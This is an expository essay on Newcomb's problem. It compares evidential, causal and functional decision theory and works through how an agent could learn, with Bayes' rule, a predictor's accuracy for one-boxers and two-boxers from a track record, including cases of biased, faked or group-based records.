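# How an agent should learn that a predictor models its decisions

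## Newcomb's problem and what an agent must learn about a predictor

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will bring. The agent faces a predictor, a system that forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. The physicist William Newcomb stated the problem in 1960 but never published it (Wolpert and Benford, 2010), and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Philosophers have disagreed ever since about what the agent should do, and most assume that the agent already knows how accurate the predictor is. In practice, an agent would have to learn this from the record of other people's choices and its own, so the puzzle also belongs to learning theory, the study of how an agent can form accurate beliefs or good habits from data.

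### The problem and its payoffs

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only the second of two boxes (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). The first box contains $1,000. The second contains either $1,000,000 or nothing, depending on how a Being with great powers of prediction expected the agent to choose. The Being put the million in the second box if it expected one-boxing, and left the box empty if it expected the agent to two-box or to let a random event decide. The agent knows these rules, and the contents of the boxes are already fixed when it chooses.

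Nozick put no number on the Being's reliability. In his restatement of the problem for Martin Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, the agent has "enormous confidence" in the Being, which has correctly predicted the agent's own choices in many other situations and many other people's choices in this one. Later versions usually make the $1,000 box transparent, as in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008), and often include a figure for the predictor's record, such as 99% correct in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017).

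| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for taking both boxes is the dominance argument. One act dominates another when it does better in every state of the world. By the time the agent chooses, the million is either in the box or not, and in each column of the table two-boxing pays $1,000 more. So the agent should take both, and it does not need an opinion about which column it is in.

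The case for taking one box is an argument from expected value. An agent that takes both boxes will almost certainly find that the predictor foresaw this, and will leave with $1,000. An agent that takes only the second box will almost certainly leave with a million. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* with a solution, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Five recommended cheating, and the rest thought the conditions or the predictor impossible. (People who write to magazines about paradoxes are hardly a random sample.)

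Many of those readers objected that the dominance argument is a safe guide only if the probability of each state stays the same whatever the agent does, and here a full box is much more probable given one-boxing. If the states are instead "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", their probabilities may well be independent of the choice, but two-boxing no longer dominates. When the predictor is right, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. When the predictor is wrong, one-boxing pays nothing and two-boxing pays $1,001,000.

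Nozick had considered this restriction on dominance himself and rejected it because of cases like this one. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also inclines its carriers toward scholarship. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball, but becoming an academic would be evidence that S was his father and that he will die young. Nozick calls it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, since the choice has no effect on who his father was. He thought that the choice in Newcomb's problem likewise has no effect on whether the million is in the box. But he was cautious about the comparison, because whatever makes the first case clear and Newcomb's problem hard might also be a reason to decide them differently.

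### Three decision theories

An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act whose expected payoff, conditional on performing it, is highest. It treats its own choice as evidence about the state of the world, along with everything else it knows. To apply the rule here, the agent needs the chance that the prediction is right given one-boxing (R1) and the chance that it is right given two-boxing (R2). These can differ, but suppose for now that both equal R. Then the expected payoffs are

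one-boxing: R × 1,000,000

two-boxing: (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000 = 1,001,000 − R × 1,000,000

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when R × 2,000,000 is greater than 1,001,000, which means R must be above 0.5005. At R = 0.9, one-boxing yields $900,000 on average and two-boxing yields $101,000. For a large prize M and a small prize K, the cutoff is 1/2 + K/(2M), so it rises to 0.55 when M is only ten times K.

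A cutoff of 0.5005 is surprisingly low for a problem usually told about a near-infallible Being. A predictor that beats a coin by a tenth of a percentage point clears it. Nozick presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everybody would take both boxes. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) disagrees and thinks many people would still take one. He has no survey to support this, but philosophers routinely discuss the problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time, and the same kind of calculation applies at 51%.

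Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. This includes the contents of the box. Let q be the agent's probability, before it chooses, that the box is full. One-boxing is then worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of q, so a CDT agent two-boxes however accurate it believes the predictor to be. Causal decision theorists accept that one-boxers end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they usually reply that the problem is an odd one that rewards irrationality. Some add that a rational person who saw the problem coming would cultivate a disposition to one-box, even though one-boxing itself remains irrational.

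Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is computed. They compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither influences the other, but someone who sees one display the sum of 6288 and 1048 can be fairly sure what the other will display for the same sum. If the predictor uses an accurate model of the agent, the agent's decision procedure in effect runs in two places. When the agent imagines two-boxing, it should therefore also imagine the model two-boxing and the opaque box being empty, so an FDT agent takes one box. In Nozick's career example, it would become an academic, because a gene contains no model of anyone's reasoning. Some object that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor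 pays for a predicted act, however the agent arrives at it, and that any agent is free to be a predictable one-boxer. They also concede that they have no satisfactory general account of how an FDT agent should reason about what would follow if a fixed mathematical function had a different output from its actual one.

What each theory requires the agent to know matters more here than which theory is right. An EDT agent needs the two conditional accuracies, given everything else it knows about itself. An FDT agent needs to know whether the forecast depends on its decision procedure or merely correlates with it, which depends on how the predictor works. A CDT agent needs only q, which drops out of the comparison in this problem but not in related problems where neither act dominates.

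### From a stipulated predictor to a learned one

The standard problem assumes that the agent has all this knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the reliability of the prediction among the features the agent knows. Although *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) is about agents that learn from reward, it also describes the standard scenario as one in which the agent knows every aspect. Neal, who is unusually explicit about this assumption, requires participants to believe they know R, on evidence so strong that they ignore the possibility of error. He also requires that nothing else they know, about themselves or the progress of their own deliberation, should rationally move their estimate away from R.

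Those conditions are reasonable for a clean test of EDT against CDT, but a real agent would lack them. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, allows for this difference by giving each agent in his equations a subjective model, separate from the facts it models. But for Newcomb's problem he assumes, for simplicity, that the agents' models are correct, and he doesn't address how they might have become correct.

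Such an agent would need evidence about how often the predictor is right, how it makes its predictions, and whether it would predict this particular agent correctly whichever option the agent chose.

An agent that has seen enough past cases should be able to learn how often the predictor is right by counting. The predictor's method is harder to learn, because very different methods can be equally accurate. Neal describes a predictor that sorts people into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and predicts that each person will do what most people in their category have done before. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a predictor with a representation of the individual agent, which might be a mental picture, notes on paper or a computer simulation. Either predictor could be right nine times in ten. The method matters directly to an FDT agent, and it also matters to any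 agent that wonders whether the predictor will stay accurate when circumstances change.

A long record of success can leave open whether the predictor would be right about this agent whichever way it chose. One of Nozick's correspondents, the economist William Bamberger, objected that one-boxers compare the average winnings of people who took one box with those of people who took two, when they need to know what a given individual would get from each choice. Nozick agreed that this was the difficulty. Part of the difficulty is that an agent makes only one of the two choices on a given occasion, so it can check the forecast only against what it did.

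Sjölander models what would happen if somebody changed the decision theory that people follow, for instance through education. With Nozick's payoffs, and some assumptions that make EDT agents one-box and CDT agents two-box, EDT brings in more money only if switching people from CDT to EDT lowers the probability of a two-boxing forecast by more than 0.001. An accuracy above 0.5005 also implies a difference of more than 0.001, between the probability of a full box given one-boxing and given two-boxing. But that difference, which the EDT agent uses, is a correlation between choices and forecasts, while Sjölander's is the effect that changing how people decide would have on the forecasts. A predictor that relied only on age, sex and schooling might show a large correlation and no effect.

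The published versions of the problem differ in how much evidence they give the agent about the predictor. Nozick's agent has seen the Being correctly predict other people's choices in this situation and its own choices in other situations, but never its own choice in this one. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that their predictor's 99% record comes from "similar predictions". Leslie (1991) gives a much better record. His player has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, sometimes taking one box and sometimes both, deciding at the last moment and often as randomly as he could manage. Every time, a note in the opaque box has shown that Professor Laplace foresaw the choice. This is strong evidence that the professor would be right about this player whichever choice he made. It also rules out methods too crude to predict a choice made at random, but it gives no other evidence of how the professor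 does it.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The standard way to turn such records into beliefs is Bayes' rule, and its most convenient form here uses odds. The odds of one hypothesis against another are the ratio of their probabilities. When the agent makes an observation, it updates as follows:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation under the first hypothesis ÷ probability of the observation under the second)

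The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If there are several observations, and they are independent under each hypothesis, the agent multiplies by the ratio for each one.

Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses. Either the predictor has skill and is right with probability 0.9, whichever way people choose, or it tosses a coin and is right with probability 0.5. The agent starts with odds of 1 to 9 in favor of skill, a probability of 0.1. It then watches the predictor get five people right. Each success multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, so five successes multiply them by about 18.9. The new odds are 18.9 to 9, or about 2.1 to 1, a probability of about 0.68. A failure on the sixth person would multiply the odds by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and lower the probability to about 0.30.

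None of this would have changed what an EDT agent does, if it takes the hypotheses to apply to itself as they do to everyone else. Before it saw any predictions, its estimate of R was already 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54, above the 0.5005 it needed. A probability of skill of just over 1 in 800 would have been enough to exceed 0.5005. At these stakes an EDT agent can be very unsure how often the predictor is right and still know what to do. Its decision is much more sensitive to doubt about whether the 0.9 would hold for its own case and for both of its options.

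The rule also shows why counting a predictor's successes is a poor way to learn its method. Suppose one predictor models each person in detail, another uses a questionnaire, and both are right with probability 0.9. Every success and every failure then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a thousand cases leave the odds between the two hypotheses unchanged. The agent needs cases in which the two methods differ in accuracy, such as predictions about people who lied on the questionnaire. If the questionnaire method would be right about a liar with probability 0.5 and the detailed model with probability 0.9, each success with a liar multiplies the odds in favour of the detailed model by 1.8.

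## What a track record shows about accuracy

If an agent pools all of a predictor's past cases, it gets the overall accuracy, which is the share of all predictions that were right. If it counts one-boxers and two-boxers separately, it gets estimates of R1 and R2. An EDT agent needs the separate estimates, and the overall accuracy can be high even when R1 or R2 is very low.

### Levi's objection

The philosopher Isaac Levi (1975), in *Newcomb's Many Problems*, argued that this leaves Newcomb's problem without a determinate answer. On Neal's reading, Levi took a highly accurate predictor to be one with a high overall accuracy, which is a weighted average:

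overall accuracy = (share of one-boxers × R1) + (share of two-boxers × R2)

If nearly everyone two-boxes, overall accuracy depends almost entirely on R2, and R1 could be anything. For example, if 99 out of 100 people take both boxes and the predictor is right about all 99, it is at least 99% accurate even if it was wrong about the one-boxer.

Clark and Shackel (2006), in *The Dr. Psycho Paradox and Newcomb's Problem*, give a slightly different version of the argument. It starts from how often the predictor's forecasts come true, which is the chance of a choice given a prediction, whereas EDT needs the chance of a prediction given a choice. Suppose a predictor expects 2 people out of 100 to one-box, and both do. It expects the other 98 to two-box, and 90 do. At least 91% of its forecasts of each kind come true, but it foresaw only 2 of the 10 one-boxers, so R1 is 0.2.

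Neal replies that the problem should require both conditional accuracies to be high, because that is what skill at prediction means, however many people choose each option. This is a good answer for someone writing the problem, who can stipulate the accuracies, but an agent with only a track record has to find out whether both are high.

### The condition for taking one box

The cutoff of 0.5005 assumed that R1 and R2 were equal. When they differ, an EDT agent compares the same expected payoffs, using R1 for one-boxing and R2 for two-boxing. With M for the million and K for the thousand, it one-boxes when

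R1 × M > (1 − R2) × M + K

Dividing by M and rearranging gives

R1 + R2 > 1 + K/M = 1.001

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, states the same condition as an average. The mean of the agent's two conditional probabilities has to exceed 0.5005. Unlike the overall accuracy, this average gives the two choices equal weight, however many people made each. Lewis calls it "not a very high standard of reliability", and his argument relies on its being low. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, each of two people does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Lewis treats the other prisoner as a rough replica of the agent, whose choice could predict the agent's own well enough to pass 0.5005. (Lewis himself would take both boxes at any level of accuracy.)

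A predictor with no skill predicts one-boxing equally often for people who will one-box and people who will two-box. If it predicts one-boxing a fraction g of the time, R1 is g and R2 is 1 − g, so they sum to 1 whatever g is. For any predictor, R1 + R2 − 1 is the difference between how often one-boxers find a full box and how often two-boxers do. One set of probabilities in Clark and Shackel fits a predictor with no skill that fills the box three-quarters of the time, in a population where three-quarters of people one-box. This predictor is right 62.5% of the time, but R1 is 0.75 and R2 is 0.25, which sum to 1.

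The condition also shows that Neal asks for more than EDT needs. The predictor that foresaw only 2 of 10 one-boxers was right about all 90 two-boxers, so its R2 is 1 and its R1 + R2 is 1.2. On those figures, one-boxing is worth $200,000 and two-boxing $1,000. In general, R1 + R2 is above 1 whenever one-boxing is more common after a one-box forecast than after a two-box forecast, though it may not be above 1 by the necessary 0.001. Levi's argument is more damaging in Neal's version, since a predictor with no skill at all can have a high overall accuracy.

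### Two records of 100 people

Suppose two predictors have each made predictions about 100 people, of whom 10 one-boxed and 90 two-boxed. Predictor A predicted two-boxing every time. Predictor B tried to distinguish the one-boxers from the two-boxers and made some mistakes in both groups.

| | Right about one-boxers | Right about two-boxers | Overall accuracy | R1 + R2 from raw counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
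| Predictor A | 0 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 90% | 1.0 |
| Predictor B | 8 of 10 | 81 of 90 | 89% | 1.7 |

Predictor A has higher overall accuracy than Predictor B but no skill. An EDT agent that used the raw frequencies as its probabilities would two-box against A, expecting $1,000 rather than the $0 it would expect from one-boxing. Against B it would one-box, expecting $800,000 rather than the $101,000 it would expect from two-boxing.

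This also happens in less extreme cases. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people are in a category where 5% one-box, and 20% are in a category where 55% do. A predictor that predicts the majority choice in each category has an R1 of 0.733 and an R2 of 0.894. It is right about 87% of people, while a predictor that always said "two boxes" would be right about 85%. Using the categories adds only two percentage points to the overall accuracy but raises R1 + R2 from 1 to about 1.63.

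Neal wants the two accuracies to be equal, as in the standard problem. With these categories, both can be at most 0.77, and to reach that the predictor has to pick some people in the first category at random and predict that they will one-box. Its overall accuracy is then eight percentage points lower than it could get by making the same prediction for everyone.

### Updating on the records

With only ten one-boxers, the raw frequency is a shaky estimate of R1. A Bayesian agent would start with a prior distribution over R1 and another over R2, and update each on the cases that bear on it. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. Suppose the predictor is right in s cases out of n, and the agent treats the cases as independent given the accuracy. Its new distribution is then a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and n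 − s + 1, and the mean is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The agent would get the same result by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. EDT's expected payoffs depend on R1 and R2 only through their means, so the agent can substitute those means directly into the condition.

For predictor B the means are 9/12 and 82/92, which sum to about 1.64, so the agent one-boxes. For predictor A they are 1/12 and 91/92, which sum to about 1.07. This is also above 1.001, so the agent one-boxes again. It expects about $83,000 from one-boxing and about $12,000 from two-boxing, even though A has never predicted that anyone would one-box and every one-boxer in the record got nothing.

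Before it saw A's record, the same agent would have taken both boxes, because its uniform priors each had a mean of 1/2 and their sum, 1, is just short of 1.001. So a hundred predictions made without any skill have moved it from two-boxing to one-boxing, and have raised its probability that R1 + R2 is above 1 from 50% to 89%.

The imaginary cases cause this. Adding one success and one failure to the record of ten one-boxers raises the estimate of R1 from 0 to 0.083, while adding them to the record of ninety two-boxers lowers the estimate of R2 only from 1 to 0.989. This distortion shrinks slowly as the record grows. If one person in ten one-boxes, A's record has to cover almost 8,900 people before the agent goes back to taking both boxes.

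If the full box held only $10,000, 100 cases would have been enough, because R1 + R2 would have to exceed 1.1, and 1.07 would fall short. When the prize is a thousand times the sure payment, the decision depends on differences in probability too small for 100 cases to detect, so the agent has to rely on its prior.

### Constant guess or skill

The two uniform priors are also independent of each other, and this is a strange thing to assume about a predictor. If it says the same thing about everyone, a low R1 and a high R2 come together. An agent can allow for this by treating "constant guess" and "skilled" as rival hypotheses and using the odds form of Bayes' rule. Under "constant guess", the predictor always says "two boxes". Under "skilled", R1 and R2 have the same uniform priors as before. (That is a generous use of the word, because it includes some very bad predictors.)

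Given how the 100 people chose, A's forecasts have probability 1 under "constant guess". Under "skilled", the agent averages over the possible accuracies. The average of (1 − R1)^10 is 1/11 and the average of R2^90 is 1/91, so the forecasts have probability 1/1001. The record therefore multiplies the odds in favor of "constant guess" by 1,001. An agent that started with even odds now gives "skilled" a probability of about 0.001. Its estimate of R1 + R2 is about 1.00007, and it takes both boxes. It would one-box only if it had started with odds above 14 to 1 in favor of "skilled".

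Each person who makes the rarer choice provides much more evidence than each person who makes the common one. Suppose a skilled predictor is right with probability 0.9 whichever way people choose. Each one-boxer that A failed to predict multiplies the odds in favor of "constant guess" by 10, while each two-boxer multiplies them by only about 1.11.

Predictor B cannot be making a constant guess, since it forecast one-boxing 17 times. But it might be guessing at random, predicting one-boxing at some fixed rate regardless of the person. If the agent puts a uniform prior on that rate too, B's record favors "skilled" over random guessing by about 21,000 to 1, despite B's lower overall accuracy.

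The same comparison is much less decisive for A. Most rates of random guessing would have produced at least a few forecasts of one-boxing, and A made none, so its record favors random guessing over "skilled" by only about 10 to 1. An agent that began with even odds between those two would estimate R1 + R2 at about 1.007 and would still take one box. The agent's choice can therefore depend on which kind of unskilled predictor it considers, as well as on whether it considers one at all.

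### How a record can mislead

These calculations assume the record is honest and complete. Even then, the agent can remain quite uncertain about the predictor's accuracy on the rarer choice. After B's record, the standard deviation of the agent's distribution is about 0.12 for R1 and 0.03 for R2. In the extreme case, the record contains only two-boxers. If the predictor is right about all 100 of them, uniform priors leave the agent's estimate of R1 at 1/2 and put its estimate of R2 at about 0.99. The agent then values one-boxing at $500,000 based only on its prior for R1.

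A record may also leave out some cases, and how misleading this is depends on how the remaining cases were selected. Suppose a journalist tracks down all ten of B's one-boxers and a random ten of its two-boxers. The overall accuracy in this sample will be about 85% instead of 89%, but R1 and R2 should be about the same as before. Selecting cases by whether the prediction was right is much more misleading. Suppose a predictor tosses a coin for each of 100 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers and gets half of each group right, and its promoters then hide nine out of ten failures. That leaves 50 successes and 5 failures in each group, so the predictor appears to be 91% accurate for both one-boxers and two-boxers.

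Separating the cases by choice doesn't reveal whether the promoters left out failures, but knowing how they decide which cases to publish would help. If they publish only successes, the published cases will all be successes however accurate the predictor is. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the agent learns nothing about accuracy from them unless it also knows the total number of cases, including unpublished ones.

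Somebody could also invent the record outright, as Neal proposes in his plan for building a real Newcomb predictor. The predictor first has to learn how people in each category choose. Neal doubts that asking them would work, because people often behave differently when the situation is real. The predictor must therefore convince an initial group that it is accurate before it has the data it needs to predict accurately. Neal suggests bribing people to pose as past participants and testify that it predicted them correctly. It might have to fake some evidence again when the real predictions begin. If it then achieves the accuracy it advertises, which may itself affect how people choose, later participants will have true beliefs based on genuine evidence, even though similar testimony deceived the initial group.

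The possibility of fraud makes a perfect record less impressive. An honest predictor that is right with probability 0.9 would get 20 people out of 20 right only about 12% of the time, while someone inventing a perfect record can report one every time. So if an agent hears of 20 successes and no failures, the odds that the record was invented, rather than achieved by such a predictor, go up by a factor of about 8.

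### Shafir and Tversky's experiment

In *Thinking through uncertainty*, the psychologists Shafir and Tversky (1992) gave people an invented track record. Their 40 subjects first answered several dozen questions, including Prisoners' Dilemma problems, for points worth small amounts of money. In the last problem, they could take both boxes or only Box B. Box A held 20 points, and Box B might hold 250. The experimenters said that a program recently developed at MIT had analyzed the subjects' earlier answers and predicted their choice. They also said that 92% of earlier participants who took only Box B had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both boxes.

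The experimenters stated both conditional accuracies, 0.92 for one-boxers (R1) and 0.83 for two-boxers (R2). With 20 points in one box and a possible 250 in the other, one-boxing has the higher average payoff if R1 + R2 exceeds 1.08, and here the sum is 1.75. One-boxing is worth 230 points on average and two-boxing 62.5. Of the 40 subjects, 26 (65%) took one box and 14 took both.

The program did not exist, but Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal points out that these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on. The overall accuracy of about 70% is also not much better than the 65% from guessing "one box" every time. The two rates add up to 1.41, which is more encouraging,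 since always guessing "one box" would give a sum of 1. To Neal, the result suggests that a real program of this kind might reach an accuracy well above one half.

The experiment has several weaknesses as a test of Newcomb's problem. Neal lists the unequal accuracies, which he considers minor, and the false claim about the program. He is more concerned that the stakes were around a dollar. Subjects may have cared about something other than the money, and they had little reason to question the program's success or think for long about their choice. He also cannot tell whether they had good reason to apply the figures to themselves. The subjects saw two percentages and no individual cases, so their choices provide little evidence of how people would estimate a predictor's accuracy from a record.

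The 65% may not reflect a calculation from those percentages either. Shafir and Tversky attributed it to quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if their choice could influence an outcome even though they don't really believe it can. In a 1979 experiment, 17 of 19 participants took one box, but they may have believed that their choice could affect the earlier prediction. Shafir and Tversky used a computer program as the predictor partly to discourage this belief. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes two newer studies. In the first, most participants again took one box. The second did more to rule out backward causation, and most of its participants took both boxes.

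## Whether the record applies to this agent

A predictor's track record describes other people. Even if the record is honest, complete and long enough to show that R1 and R2 are both 0.9, an EDT agent still needs the chance that the predictor is right about this particular agent. The agent knows much about itself that isn't in the record, such as what it has read and how its deliberation has gone so far, and some of that knowledge might make 0.9 the wrong figure to use.

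### Two conditions on accuracy

Neal makes this gap explicit by placing two separate conditions on a Newcomb problem. The first is about the population. Write C for a correct prediction, A1 for taking one box and A2 for taking two. For an outside observer who relies on objective information, such as past frequencies,

Pr(C given A1) = Pr(C given A2) = R

The second condition is about the agent's own beliefs. Let B be everything the agent knows that could bear on how predictable it is. Then, for the agent,

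Pr(C given A1 and B) = Pr(C given A2 and B) = R

B might include the facts that the agent lives in Paris, has a headache, hated a course on decision theory, or has just remembered Nozick's argument for taking both boxes. The second condition holds if none of this should move the agent's estimate away from R. Neal allows a small tolerance because no real agent would meet the condition exactly.

EDT requires the second condition because it conditions the expected payoffs of one-boxing and two-boxing on everything the agent knows. The population figure therefore belongs in the formula only if it equals the personal figure.

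According to Neal, the philosopher Ellery Eells drew a similar distinction in 1981. Eells's Type-A beliefs concern a participant picked at random, and his Type-B beliefs concern the specific person who is deciding. Only Type-B beliefs should guide the decision. Neal adds that Eells then assumed that every participant is rational, which breaks the second condition, presumably because rational people would all choose alike. An agent that knew what rationality required would then also know the forecast.

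Another philosopher, Arif Ahmed, closes the gap by stipulating that nobody who faces the problem has evidence that relevantly distinguishes them from the others who face it. A learning agent can't stipulate this, so it has to decide which past cases resemble its own. This is a reference-class problem, because every agent belongs to many classes and the predictor may be more accurate in some than in others.

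### A predictor that sorts people into groups

The difficulty is easiest to see with a simple predictor, such as Neal's category predictor, which sorts people by observable traits. Four yes-or-no traits, such as whether someone was born in North America or has a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres, give 16 categories. The traits don't have to cause anyone's choice; height might help only because it is a clue to a person's sex. The predictor finds what share of the population is in each category and how often people in that category take one box. It then sets the probability that it will forecast one-boxing for each category.

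In the two-group case from the previous section, 8,000 of the 10,000 people are in Group 1, where 5% (400 people) one-box. The other 2,000 are in Group 2, where 55% (1,100 people) one-box. That makes 1,500 one-boxers and 8,500 two-boxers in all.

Forecasting the majority choice in each group left the predictor less accurate about one-boxers than about two-boxers (0.733 against 0.894). To make the two accuracies equal, it continues to forecast one-boxing for everyone in Group 2 and also does so for a fraction p of Group 1, picked at random. Then

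R1 = (1,100 + 400p) / 1,500

R2 = 7,600 × (1 − p) / 8,500

These are equal when p is about 0.139, and both are then about 0.770. The results look very different when the agent counts the groups separately:

| | One-boxers predicted correctly | Two-boxers predicted correctly | R1 + R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 55 of 400 | 6,547 of 7,600 | 1.00 |
| Group 2 | 1,100 of 1,100 | 0 of 900 | 1.00 |
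| Everyone | 1,155 of 1,500 | 6,547 of 8,500 | 1.54 |

The predictor's skill comes entirely from the difference between the groups. Within each group it has no skill, because it cannot tell one-boxers from two-boxers.

### An agent that knows its group, and one that doesn't

Suppose an agent knows that it is in Group 1 and that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for 13.9% of that group. The agent's chance of finding a full box is 0.139 whether it one-boxes or two-boxes. One-boxing is worth about $139,000 and two-boxing $1,000 more, so an EDT agent takes both boxes, like a CDT agent. In Group 2 the agent is certain that the box is full, and it again takes both. The agent's group screens off its choice from the prediction, meaning that once the agent takes its group into account, its choice gives it no further evidence about the box. The predictor is still 77% accurate for both one-boxers and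 two-boxers in the population, but an agent that knows this much about its group doesn't need that figure to decide.

Now suppose that the agent knows all the same figures except which group it is in. This would be hard to believe if the groups depended on age or birthplace, but it is plausible for brain volume or a gene variant. Before choosing, the agent gives itself a probability of 0.2 of being in Group 2. Its choice is now evidence about its group. Of the people who one-box, 73.3% are in Group 2, while of the people who two-box only 10.6% are. The chance of a full box is therefore

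given one-boxing: 0.733 + 0.267 × 0.139 = 0.770

given two-boxing: 0.106 + 0.894 × 0.139 = 0.230

The prediction is right with probability 0.770 whether the agent one-boxes or two-boxes. Neal's second condition holds, and an EDT agent one-boxes because it expects $770,000 from one-boxing and $231,000 from two-boxing.

An EDT agent's decision can thus depend on whether it has had a genetic test. If it expected to learn its group before choosing, it would expect to take both boxes whatever the result and receive about $312,000 on average. It would do better by its own standard to refuse the test, even if the test were free.

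Critics of EDT regard this kind of dependence as a fault. Neal cites an argument by John Pollock, who imagines that the predictor relies on a gene. An agent that had tested for the gene would take both boxes whichever variant it had, so Pollock concludes that it should take both even without testing. Ahmed replies that the agent faces two different problems, because its choice is a symptom of what is in the box before the test but not afterwards. The agent can therefore choose differently in the two cases without being inconsistent. Both sides can accept all the probabilities above. They disagree about whether a correlation that would disappear with more information is a reason to act.

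### The philosophy student

Hoefer, Viger and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, tell a story in which what the agent knows is easy to overlook. An oracle named Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, makes the predictions for a game show. The first contestant, a single working parent of three, takes one box and wins a million dollars. The second is a graduate student in philosophy and mentions that Cassandra asked her about nothing else. She takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000.

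Neal thinks the student chose well, although the story is meant to make two-boxers look foolish. She knows the only question Cassandra asks, and she knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes (her classmates have just been scoffing at the first contestant). So she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides. Neal notes that most defenders of both EDT and CDT would take both boxes if they could see the contents, and the student is in nearly the same position.

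Hoefer and colleagues give a general argument for one-boxing. They hold that a rational person's decisions cohere with the rest of her psychology over time, much as a golf swing includes a follow-through after the ball has gone. Her choice and the predictor's forecast therefore have a common cause in her psychology. This might be a good reason to expect the two to correlate when the predictor has studied her in depth. The argument doesn't help the student, because Cassandra used a single fact about the student, who knows what it was.

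Neal tries to repair the story. Suppose the student has only just begun her degree, after a career in military intelligence, and hasn't heard what other philosophy students think of the problem. If she considers herself typical of them, her own choice is evidence of how they choose, and so of Cassandra's forecast. But she might think her earlier career makes her atypical. Former intelligence officers are so rare among philosophy students that Cassandra could be right about 99% of the students without being able to predict the former officers at all.

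Real groups of philosophers differ less than the story implies. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a forum post, reports a survey in which 31.4% of 931 philosophy faculty favoured two boxes, compared with 61.3% of 31 specialists in decision theory. Much of this gap arises because 47.4% of the larger group gave some other answer. Among people who picked a side, 60% of the faculty and 70% of the specialists favoured two boxes. A predictor that forecast two-boxing for every specialist would do better than chance, but it would be far less accurate than Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time. The survey question was also hypothetical, with no money at stake.

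### Knowing one's group but not how it chooses

Most agents would know many of the groups they belong to but have little idea how their members choose. Even experts have guessed badly. When the philosopher Robert Stalnaker first encountered the problem, he assumed nearly everyone would take both boxes, and that this explained how a predictor could be right 90% of the time.

For an agent in this position, its own choice is one observation of how people in its group choose. Neal calculates how much the observation is worth when there are two groups and R is 0.7. The agent knows both groups' shares of the population and which group it is in. It then reasons as follows:

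1. It starts with a uniform prior over the one-boxing rate in each group.
2. It discards every pair of rates with which a category predictor could not reach an accuracy of 0.7 for both choices.
3. For each remaining pair, it works out how often the predictor must forecast one-boxing in each group.
4. It considers a choice, and gives more weight to the pairs that make this choice more common in its own group.
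5. It averages the forecasts for its group, using these weights, to get the probability that the prediction is right.

The answer is the same for one-boxing and two-boxing, apart from small sampling errors in the calculation:

| Shares of the two groups | Agent in the larger group | Agent in the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.727 | 0.660 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.717 | 0.631 |
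| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.704 | 0.620 |

When the groups differ in size, the confidence of an agent in the smaller one should be below R. A predictor can do badly with a fifth of the population and still reach 0.7 overall if it does slightly better than that with everyone else.

When the groups are equal, the agent's probability is exactly R because nothing distinguishes its group from the other. Neal proves this for any number of equal groups, as long as the agent's prior is shift symmetric, meaning that moving the groups' labels round in a circle doesn't change it. Because of this symmetry, the agent arrives at the same probability whichever group it is in. These probabilities must average to R, which is what the agent would believe if it didn't know its group, so each of them is R.

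One-boxing and two-boxing give matching answers because of a different symmetry. If the prior is symmetric between the two choices, so that a one-boxing rate of 0.3 is as likely as 0.7, the agent's confidence in the prediction is the same whichever choice it makes. That confidence can still differ from R, as the unequal groups in the table show.

The agent's probability of a correct prediction can also return to R if the agent knows even less. Suppose it knows that one group contains 80% of people and the other 20%, but not which group it belongs to. It has a 0.8 chance of being in the larger group, so its probability of a correct prediction is 0.8 × 0.717 + 0.2 × 0.631 = 0.700. This kind of uncertainty should be common. As Neal says, few people have any clear idea how many others have high blood pressure, play tennis and read the *Iliad* at school.

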